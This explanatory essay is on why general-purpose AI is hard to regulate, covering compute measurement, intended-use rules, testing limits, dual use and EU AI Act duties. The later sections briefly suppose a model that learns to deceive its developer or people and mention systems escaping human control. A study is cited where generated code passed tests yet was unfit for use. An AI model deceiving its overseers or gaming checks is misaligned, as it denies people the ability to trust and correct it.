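# Why general-purpose AI is hard to govern, and how concentrated compute and data shape the options

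## What general-purpose AI is and what it is made from

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different tasks. A single model can summarise a contract, write computer code, answer a chemistry question and make up a bedtime story, and companies build the same model into products as different as customer-service chatbots and programming tools. Earlier AI products mostly did one job each, such as scoring loan applications or ranking job candidates.

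Economists use a similar phrase, "general-purpose technology", for a technology that changes a whole economy over decades. This is much broader than a general-purpose AI model, which is a particular piece of software, though AI may well be a general-purpose technology too.

### General-purpose technologies

Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples of a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates the three properties that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used to define the idea. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so keeps getting cheaper for its users, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes in the sectors that adopt it.

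Electricity had all three, though the benefits took a long time to arrive. Jovanovic and Rousseau date its spread through American industry from 1894, when it supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing sector, to about 1929, when adoption levelled off. Productivity growth fell in the early years and picked up only after 1915, as centralised power grids and machines with their own motors became common. Textile mills had at first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts that steam had turned, which left the rest of the factory much as it was.

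Most technologies have each of the three properties to some extent, as Jovanovic and Rousseau point out, so the label marks a difference of degree. Writing for the OECD, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, appears to show all three. A general-purpose technology raises productivity growth for much longer than an invention like the light bulb, which raised it only until the market was full. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, regard the future effect of generative AI on productivity as uncertain. This uncertainty matters much more for growth forecasts than for governance, because a technology used in medicine, banking and schools at once concerns many regulators whether or not it speeds up the economy.

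In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, the political scientist Allan Dafoe expects AI to be "plausibly" the quintessential general-purpose technology. He expects it to bring growth, but also to displace workers, shift wealth and power between groups and countries, and have civilian and military uses that are hard to separate. AI is also an information technology. Information is expensive to produce the first time and cheap to reproduce, which tends to favour a few large firms, but it is also hard to keep control of because people can copy it. Dafoe also treats AI as an intelligence technology, meaning one that solves cognitive tasks, and compares it with markets, bureaucracies and a monarch's chief advisers. People have long struggled to keep such powerful institutions and advisers working in their interests, especially when those institutions or advisers have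 more information.

Dafoe presents these claims as hypotheses and acknowledges that the intelligence view has the least developed literature. The information view is better supported. It explains why a finished AI system is easy to copy even though few firms have the resources to make one, a combination that is awkward for policy.

### One model, many tasks

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Such a model is a very large file of numbers, plus the software that runs it. It is not yet a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's model GPT-5 and ChatGPT, a system that combines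 several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it unfeasible to list precisely which tasks make up a "wide range" and give examples instead. A model that can only transcribe speech, only play chess or only forecast the weather falls outside the definition, however much computing power went into it. The boundary is still unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to many problems in biology. But the Commission's usual test is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and AlphaFold 3 does none of these.

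Task-specific AI differs from general-purpose AI first in how it is trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the older method, supervised learning, as starting from a task and a set of examples labeled with the right answers. To build a loan-scoring system, a developer might collect past applications, label each one with whether the borrower repaid, and train a model to reproduce those labels, hoping it will also predict well for new applicants. For a different task, the developer usually builds a different model.

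Developers begin training general-purpose models with self-supervision, in which they hide a word in a passage of text or cut the passage short and have the model predict what is missing. Because the text itself contains the answers, nobody needs to label it, and the training data can include a large part of the internet. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. When the model predicts wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold an internal representation of how words relate to one another. According to Wang and colleagues, this representation lets the model perform tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

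This stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. It produces a base model, which developers then refine. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the base model further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images, to improve its performance in that domain. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better or, for mathematics and code, from a check on whether the answer is correct.

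Fine-tuning changes a model that already works, so a hospital or a start-up can fine-tune another developer's base model without knowing how it was built. The original developer does not need to know what the new version is for. Wang and colleagues still classify the fine-tuned model as general-purpose because it uses the same broad internal representation as the base model.

Running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, is called inference. Many recent systems write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, which takes more computing power per question but gives better results on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from the refining stage and from this extra computation during inference.

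### Data, algorithms, compute and people

Policy researchers call data, algorithms and compute (computing power) the "AI triad" of technical inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) adds the skilled people who produce and combine them. Data are the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods, including the network's design and training procedure. Compute comes from chips in data centres, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time.

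A better algorithm gets better results from the same data and chips. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, is an example. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before, so the advance came from human ingenuity.

Chips, unlike the rest of the triad, are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power. They are rivalrous, meaning that while one company is using a chip, nobody else can. They are also excludable, because a supplier or a government can keep a particular buyer from getting them. Data, algorithms and trained models are information. Copying them costs very little and leaves the original in place, so Sastry and colleagues judge them much harder to restrict than chips, though companies do keep many of their datasets, methods and models secret. Skilled people fit neither description, since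 they can't be copied but can change jobs and take their know-how with them.

A trained model is far easier to move than the equipment that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights takes storage space and a fast connection.

### Counting the compute

Compute is also easy to measure. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model, which the European Commission now includes in its guidance to companies:

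training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The six in the rule is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model processes the token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as much computation, adding four more operations. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, chiefly those relating each token to the others around it, which stay small when the model is large compared with the length of text it handles at once.

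Consider a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The word "active" is there because some models send each token through only part of the network, and parameters that sit out a calculation add nothing to the bill. For this model the rule gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission describes a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 10,000 H100s would need about twelve weeks to train the hypothetical model.

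Developers spend this much because more compute predictably improves a model. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models across a wide range of sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as compute rose. Their fitted curve implies that ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent, provided the developer also picks the best model size for the budget. Each further cut of that size costs ten times as much as the last, which favours the developers who can pay for it.

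The formula counts only passes over the training text, so it leaves out other compute, such as what developers use to generate artificial training data. It also leaves out inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but the answers add up, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute was already going to inference. Compute is also only loosely tied to what a model can do. The Commission's working test for a general-purpose model requires more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and the hypothetical model uses 360 times that amount. But the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions both above and below the threshold.

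### Levers and targets

Dafoe defines AI governance as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, so companies and standards bodies take part in it alongside governments. A governance lever is a point at which one of these bodies can act to change how people build or use AI. Examples include the sale of chips, the release of a model's weights, and a bank's decision to let a model assess borrowers. CeSIA's *Governance Foundations*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, mentions disclosure requirements, legal commands, technical standards and financial incentives as ways to act.

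A regulatory target is the thing or party that a legal duty applies to. It can be a use, such as screening job applicants by computer, which a law might allow only under certain conditions; a model, which might have to pass certain tests before release; or a company, which might have to publish a safety plan. The target can differ from the lever. For example, a law that required cloud providers to report very large training runs would use compute as its lever and companies as its target.

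How well general-purpose AI can be governed depends on three facts about the technology. First, one model serves uses that have little in common, so rules for single-purpose products fit it badly. Second, its inputs are concentrated, above all advanced chips, which few firms can make and few own in large numbers. Third, it is scalable, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

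## Why rules written for single-purpose products fit general-purpose AI badly

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to state what the medicine is for and give the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), clinical data showing that it is safe and effective for that use. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that "safe" means the benefits of a particular use outweigh the risks, so the same side effect might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. The label then states which diseases the drug is approved to treat, how to use it and what can go wrong.

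The regulator tests a product for its intended use and approves it only for that use, which also determines which agency is in charge. European product law works similarly. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. The same fabric has to meet one standard under a road and a different one in a dam.

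Even for medicines, the intended use restricts the company that sells the drug much more than the people who use it. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for another disease or at another dose, and the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* reports estimates that 12 to 38 per cent of prescriptions from doctors' offices are of this kind. Medicine can tolerate this partly because a licensed doctor decides on each such use.

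### Intended use

A general-purpose model comes with no statement of its intended use, and its maker could not write a complete one. Brookings' *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024) contrasts such a model with a loan-scoring model, which nobody would ask for medical advice or coffee shop recommendations. Even within hiring, a general-purpose model has many uses. An employer can use it to rate applications or summarise interviewers' notes, an applicant can use it to write a cover letter, and a former boss can use it to write the reference.

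The range of uses is also growing. On Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's chat site, the ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of traffic in February 2026, down from 24 per cent three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* links the change to later adopters, who use the site for a much wider range of tasks than the programmers and other specialists who came first.

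New uses can appear after release without any action by the maker. Boine and Rolnick point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, without anyone having trained it to. It had probably learned the game from descriptions in its training text, and fine-tuning on chess data would have made it much better. Other researchers used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program for one of the most contested uses of AI in public life, estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.

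European lawmakers ran into this problem when writing the AI Act. The first draft, from April 2021, used a system's "intended purpose" to determine both its risk category and the tests it had to pass. GPT-3, a leading language model with no particular purpose, had already been out for ten months. Lawmakers added separate provisions for general-purpose models only after the release of ChatGPT.

A maker can try to solve the problem by ruling out certain uses. Under US law, software intended for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device and so fall under the FDA's authority. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that over 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, but describes the new product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

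A disclaimer may not settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA may also look at a product's design and at what the company knows about actual use, and that a health chatbot without barriers against diagnosis is in effect meant for diagnosis. This is a reasonable reading of a rule that has long stopped sellers from using a label to avoid regulation. But it is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because the maker knows that people use it for almost everything and so might need approval for almost all of those uses.

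Products built on generative AI can also do more than their modest stated use. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes a hypothetical app that tells people whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. The agency generally leaves such apps alone because the risk is low. If the developer rebuilds the app on generative AI, it might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice. Similarly, software that summarises a doctor's appointment might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never made.

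Instructions do not reliably stop a general-purpose model from acting like a medical device. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to stay within the FDA's rules for software that is not a device. Both still readily gave device-like medical advice across a range of scenarios. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a regulator would need evidence of that for each product.

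Regulating a product by its intended use still works when the builder makes the product narrow. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which its maker describes as the first medical-device software in which patients interact directly with a language model. The builder did not let the model's general abilities determine the most dangerous decision, insulin dosing. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*, the model talks with patients and records their blood glucose, meals and symptoms, while a physician sets all the rules for insulin doses.

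### Testing

Regulators rely on tests to check whether a product does what its maker promises. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make tests of task-specific AI useful: a clear target, a proper scope and reproducibility. A test of a loan-scoring model has all three. The target is repayment, and the scope is limited because every input comes from the same application form. An evaluator takes past applications that the developer did not use in training and counts how often the model wrongly predicts whether the borrower repaid. Another evaluator using the same applications and measure should get the same result.

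The evaluator can also count the errors separately for men and women, or for different ethnic groups. These counts give a regulator a concrete way to check fairness.

A general-purpose model has no comparable target, because its initial training only taught it to predict text. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as "reasoning", usually with standard sets of questions or tasks called benchmarks. Wang and colleagues write that the link between benchmark scores and performance in real work is often "quite tenuous". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* criticises developers who test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim it has a broad ability such as understanding.

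People can type anything into a general-purpose model, so even a very large test covers only a small part of what they will ask, and the evaluator cannot know which part matters most. Results are also hard to reproduce because they depend on the wording of the prompt, any fine-tuning and the product around the model. Two careful evaluators can therefore test the same model on what looks like the same task and reach different conclusions.

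*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines this problem in policing. If an officer has a model summarise a witness statement, every sentence in the summary might be true, yet the summary could mislead by leaving out one important fact. With no single correct summary to compare it with, there is no simple error rate, so nobody can compare errors between ethnic groups. If the officer asks for the reasoning, the model will produce a fluent explanation that may have little to do with how it produced the summary.

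Testing is imperfect even where a computer can check the answers. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment in which models wrote code that had to pass automatic tests. Code that passed was often still unfit for use.

Relins and Birks conclude that the established evidence on AI safety in public services does not carry over to general-purpose AI. This is convincing for the model as a whole, but less so for a particular product. If a police force decides to use a model only to summarize witness statements, it can have experienced officers mark the essential facts in several hundred statements and count how often the summaries omit one. This is slower and more subjective than checking loan repayments, but the test again has a defined target and scope. The result would be weak evidence of how well the same model assesses a child's risk of abuse, so each use needs its own test.

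In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with no legal force. Under the approach the FDA is considering, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The evaluation would loosely follow the training of doctors, with benchmark tests of clinical knowledge and then confirmation in more realistic conditions, such as with real patient records or actors who play patients.

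Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds these methods reasonable but incomplete. A manufacturer normally decides what counts as a pass before testing, and the FDA paper does not explain how to do so for a device whose outputs vary. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

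### Who knows and who controls

Three or more organisations usually stand between a general-purpose model and the person it affects. A hospital, for example, might buy a triage tool from a start-up that built it on another company's model. The model developer knows how it trained the model and can change it, but may never have heard of the hospital. The start-up knows what the tool is for but cannot inspect the training data. The hospital sees what happens to patients but has the least influence over the software.

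With task-specific AI, the developer and the customer often built the system together and could foresee most of what might go wrong. A company that builds a product on another developer's general-purpose model may not know enough about the model to do this. The FDA's 2024 paper warns that a medical device manufacturer may struggle to get basic information about a model's design and training data, and that a change to the model could alter how the device performs. The manufacturer is still responsible for the device. The agency's 2026 paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file technical information with the FDA, which device makers could then cite in their own applications.

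Only the companies that sell access to general-purpose models have records of how people use them across the whole economy, according to a Brookings paper. A regulator can survey businesses, but people are unlikely to report embarrassing or criminal uses. The AI companies have commercial reasons not to share their records, and users' privacy is a good reason to be careful about sharing them.

The split also makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Courts rarely hold a company liable for harm it could not foresee, and Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers do not pay for crimes people plan by phone. Under a more specific US rule for physical products, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work.

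This rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. An engineer can remove a faulty brake pad from a car and examine it. Fine-tuning, however, changes the model itself, so nobody can cleanly separate the original developer's contribution from that of whoever fine-tuned it. A court can still investigate who changed what, but Wang and colleagues expect this to make cases longer and more expensive.

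Developers could use the confusion to pass responsibility to the companies downstream. A group of experts argued in Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* that a standard disclaimer should not free a model's developer from responsibility, because the smaller companies downstream lack the access and resources to deal with every risk. Their argument is strongest for problems that begin in training, which only the developer can fix, and weaker for cases such as a hospital using a writing assistant to sort emergency patients.

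### Many regulators, and sometimes none

A general-purpose model falls under many regulators, often for unrelated reasons, whereas medicines have one obvious regulator in each country. Wang and colleagues give copyright, defamation and weapons security as examples. Each has its own legal tests and experts, and a specialist in image copyright has no special insight into dangerous pathogens.

Even within health care, an agency may have authority over some uses of a model but not others. The FDA's 2024 paper describes one model that could both identify tumour tissue in an image and power a chatbot that discusses the results. Software for hospital administration or general wellness usually falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The 2026 discussion paper leaves open which uses of generative AI meet that definition, a question Covington considers critical for developers.

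Doctronic, an AI service that refills prescriptions for $4, also falls on a boundary between regulators. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) says the FDA has left the service alone largely because the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine, and welcomes the result as good for patients. US states license doctors, so the service is still subject to law, but the states designed licensing for people who pass examinations, and it does not easily fit software.

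Some uses of general-purpose AI, such as writing bedtime stories or birthday poems, have no regulator because nobody wants one. The more serious gap is for dangers that belong to no single industry. *Broadening AI Regulation*, by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, argues for a central regulator because if airline regulators oversee AI in aircraft and medical regulators oversee AI in hospitals, nobody is responsible for misuse that cuts across sectors or for systems that escape human control. An existing agency could take on some of these problems if lawmakers gave it the power, so the gap alone does not prove that a new regulator is necessary.

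### The same skill for defence and attack

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Many ordinary products, such as kitchen knives, are dual-use in a weak sense. In general-purpose AI, harmful and valuable abilities can overlap so closely that a developer cannot remove the harmful one without losing the valuable one.

Software vulnerabilities are a clear case. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner did not intend, such as read private files. To find one, a person or a model reads the code for places where the program uses input without the necessary checks, then tries an input that might trigger the flaw. Defenders do this to repair the program and attackers do it to break in, but their work is nearly identical until they find the flaw. Even after that, defenders often need a working demonstration of the flaw, as attackers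 do, to test the repair.

A developer could train its model to refuse all requests to find flaws in software, but the people who maintain the software would lose that help too. The model would probably also get worse at writing secure code, because avoiding a flaw takes much the same knowledge as finding one. The developer could instead allow only defensive requests, but an attacker can pretend to be a defender. Some requests are clearly not defensive, such as one to break into a named company's computers without permission, but a request to review a file of code could come from anyone.

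Biology raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. A model that can bring together a large scientific literature and suggest experiments is useful to someone developing a vaccine. According to Wang and colleagues, it could also let people with less training attempt to make a biological weapon, and help experts design a more lethal or contagious one. Knowledge of how a virus spreads or avoids the immune system is relevant to both vaccines and weapons, so removing all of it from a model would set back medicine.

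Knowledge is also only part of what an attacker needs. Someone must turn an idea into a genetic sequence and then a living organism, and then grow, test and release it. These later stages need materials, equipment and time. Existing biosecurity rules rely heavily on controlling materials and laboratories, and Wang and colleagues think those physical barriers would probably still work if information became easier to get. They would be less useful if AI identified a route that used materials nobody controls. Developers therefore need to assess how much specific help a model gives with the hard stages. Withholding that help hinders ordinary researchers less than withholding general biology.

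### One model, four uses

Wang and colleagues mention that a single model can be used for hiring, children's stories, legal documents and computer code. Suppose four businesses each build a product for one of these uses on the same model. The table shows what a regulator or court would face in each case. It describes the law in general terms because the details vary between countries.

| Use | Main harm | Law that applies | Evidence needed |
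|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Unfair rejection of people from a particular group | Employment discrimination law | Pass rates by group among real applicants, and whether the criteria relate to the job |
| Writing children's stories | Unsuitable content, or copying of an author's work | Consumer protection and copyright law | Samples of what children receive, and comparison with the work in question |
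| Drafting legal documents | Invented cases, or disclosure of a client's secrets | Lawyers' professional rules and negligence law | A check of each citation, and records of where client information went |
| Writing code | Security flaws in finished software | Contract, negligence and product safety law | Security tests of the finished program, and records of how people reviewed it |

Anyone can spot an invented court case in a single document by looking it up, but discrimination may be invisible in individual decisions and appear only in the totals. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the tool passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women, the women's pass rate is 60 per cent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80 per cent was a warning sign. The model developer cannot make this comparison because it does not have the employer's figures.

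Almost none of the evidence in the table comes from testing the model alone. A developer could measure how often its model invents court cases, and a law firm could use that rate to choose between models. But the firm couldn't use it to find out whether a lawyer checked a document before filing it. A single safety score for all four products would leave out most of what makes each one safe or unsafe.

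### The comparison with electricity and computers

Electricity, computers and ordinary software are general too, and governments have mostly regulated what people do with them. Brian Williamson, a technology consultant, makes this case in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. Regulators dealt with specific problems such as rail safety instead of imposing widespread controls on steam power, and their rules were still useful when diesel and electric trains replaced steam. In the same way, a country that fears cheap mass surveillance needs a surveillance law that applies whether people or machines do the watching. Williamson adds that rules for AI alone would favour human decision-makers even where they are less safe or more biased.

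Much of this is right. Existing law already forbids or penalises the main harm in all four cases above, and a victim of discrimination has the same complaint whether it came from a manager or a model. Uses were also hard to foresee before AI, since nobody who sold early computers could have listed what people would do with them.

The history is less one-sided than Williamson suggests. Massachusetts introduced general rules for steam boilers in 1907, after deadly explosions, and governments regulate household wiring as well as appliances. A boiler can explode whatever machine it drives, so one set of rules for boilers made sense. Similarly, regulating AI models directly makes more sense for a danger that stays much the same across products, such as detailed help with weapons, than for unfair hiring.

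Unlike these older technologies, a general-purpose model can also supply some of the knowledge a task requires. Electricity can power a laboratory, but the people there must know what to do. A computer could always run a harmful program, but someone had to know how to write it. General-purpose models also make new applications much cheaper to build, since a new application may need only a new prompt. Relins and Birks observe that task-specific AI needed labelled data and specialist engineers, which kept the number of systems low enough for regulators and auditors to keep up.

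Appliance makers can rely on a stable voltage, but companies that build on a hosted model, which stays on its developer's servers, may find that its behaviour changes after an update. In one respect, a hosted model is easier to govern than electricity, because its developer can see requests and refuse them, while a power company does not know what its customers are doing with their electricity.

Williamson praises the regulators of steam and electricity for waiting until the dangers of particular applications became visible. Waiting is sensible when early accidents are limited and people can learn from them. Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses, but they accept that waiting does not work for catastrophic or irreversible harm, because a penalty or compensation would come too late.

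## Whether duties should fall on uses, models or companies

Lawmakers can attach legal duties to uses of AI, to models, to companies, or to a combination of the three. Rules on a use mostly bind the deployer, the organisation that uses a model for that purpose. Rules on a model bind its developer, however customers later use it. Rules on a company apply because of its size or the work it does, and can cover risks across the whole business, including those from models it never releases.

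| Target | Who has the duties | What the regulator sees | Harms it can catch | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Mainly the deployer | Results for real applicants, patients or borrowers | Discrimination, bad medical advice and other harms tied to a setting | Crimes by people who ignore the rules, and harm before any product exists |
| Model | The model's developer | Test results and technical documents | Dangerous abilities that every product built on the model shares | Harms that depend on the setting, and risks from combining models |
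| Company | Large developers of advanced models | Security, safety plans and internal use of models | Theft, sabotage and accidents with unreleased models | Harms from smaller developers and from most everyday uses |

### Rules on uses

Most existing law applies to uses, and Wang and colleagues want AI regulation to stay close to it. Software that scores borrowers, tenants or job applicants always helps someone make a decision about a person, so common rules on fairness and explanation make sense for all of it. General-purpose models have no such common function, so a rule that covers every use of a model can refer to little more than technical facts such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to the harm a particular product might do. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules on general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

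One recommendation is that regulators normally define their targets by what an AI system does and what results from it. Technical definitions encourage companies to change the technology without removing the danger. For example, European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry similar or greater risks.

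Wang and colleagues would still allow technical rules as a last resort, but only when rules on uses are clearly impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the costs. One candidate is requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people, because anyone can make such images instantly and victims struggle to get them removed. They also want regulators to look beyond AI to all the steps that lead to a harm, and to check whether AI weakens the barriers that existing law relies on.

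The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people still in control, and they think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use it. Their main argument is that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. Someone planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving away passwords, might ask a model to summarise an employee's social media posts and then write a persuasive email. Each request looks ordinary, and neither shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

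Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, at the points an attack has to pass through. These defences include email filters, browser warnings and staff training against phishing, and screening purchases of dangerous materials to prevent biological attacks. They call the wider strategy resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage from unforeseen accidents and attacks. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers. They expect nonproliferation to fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling.

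They support some duties on developers, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI develops. A review in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes.

One objection to rules on uses is that criminals ignore them. Downstream defences partly answer this, since an email filter works whether or not the sender obeys the law. But someone has to pay for these defences and keep them up to date. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). On cyberattacks, they argued in 2025 that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, and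 that restricting them would backfire unless this balance changed.

Rules on uses also come too late for harm that arises before there is a product to use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. Its eventual users could rarely detect or fix the problem, and might be harmed by it themselves.

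Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute the common belief that rules on uses are lighter. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as banking. It covered small decisions that contribute to a larger one. On their reading, a company might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A court might have rejected such a broad reading, but businesses would have had to plan for it.

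Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this concern. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" treats using AI to decide claims the same as using it to turn scanned forms into text. Rules on uses work best when they target a specific decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, and apply to an organisation that has a reputation to lose and can see the results.

### Rules on models

The European Union began with rules on uses. The 2021 draft of the AI Act banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It required chatbot providers to tell users they were talking to a machine, and it placed no new duties on most other AI. Lawmakers kept these risk tiers when they added a chapter on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

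LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) calls the Act's distinction between models and systems "somewhat artificial". If a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the tool must meet the high-risk requirements and the model must meet separate ones. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

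The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documents that the European Commission can request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk.

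Systemic risk means that a model's abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes it for any model whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must also:

- test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

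These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can show it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

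Rules on models suit dangers that carry over to every product built on the model, such as detailed help with weapons. It makes little sense for hundreds of small companies to discover the same problem separately.

But models keep changing as developers fine-tune them, combine them and connect them to other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask when a changed model becomes a new one that needs fresh disclosures. If every small change counts, developers would have to file disclosures constantly, but if few changes count, a developer could add a dangerous ability without having to tell anyone.

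Risk can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models. One is a powerful agent that can carry out long tasks by itself but has no dangerous knowledge of biology. The other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability or tendency, such as deceiving its developer. The serious drawback is that developers would then have a reason not to look for such problems, and regulators currently depend heavily on developers to find them.

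### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, which they put at five to ten in the United States. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. A company's annual spending changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for lawmakers without technical training to follow.

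One argument for placing duties on companies is that AI developers resemble banks. US law regulates banks largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulation concentrates on individual products, because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill riskier. A widely used AI model is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on continued monitoring and on how well the developer protects it.

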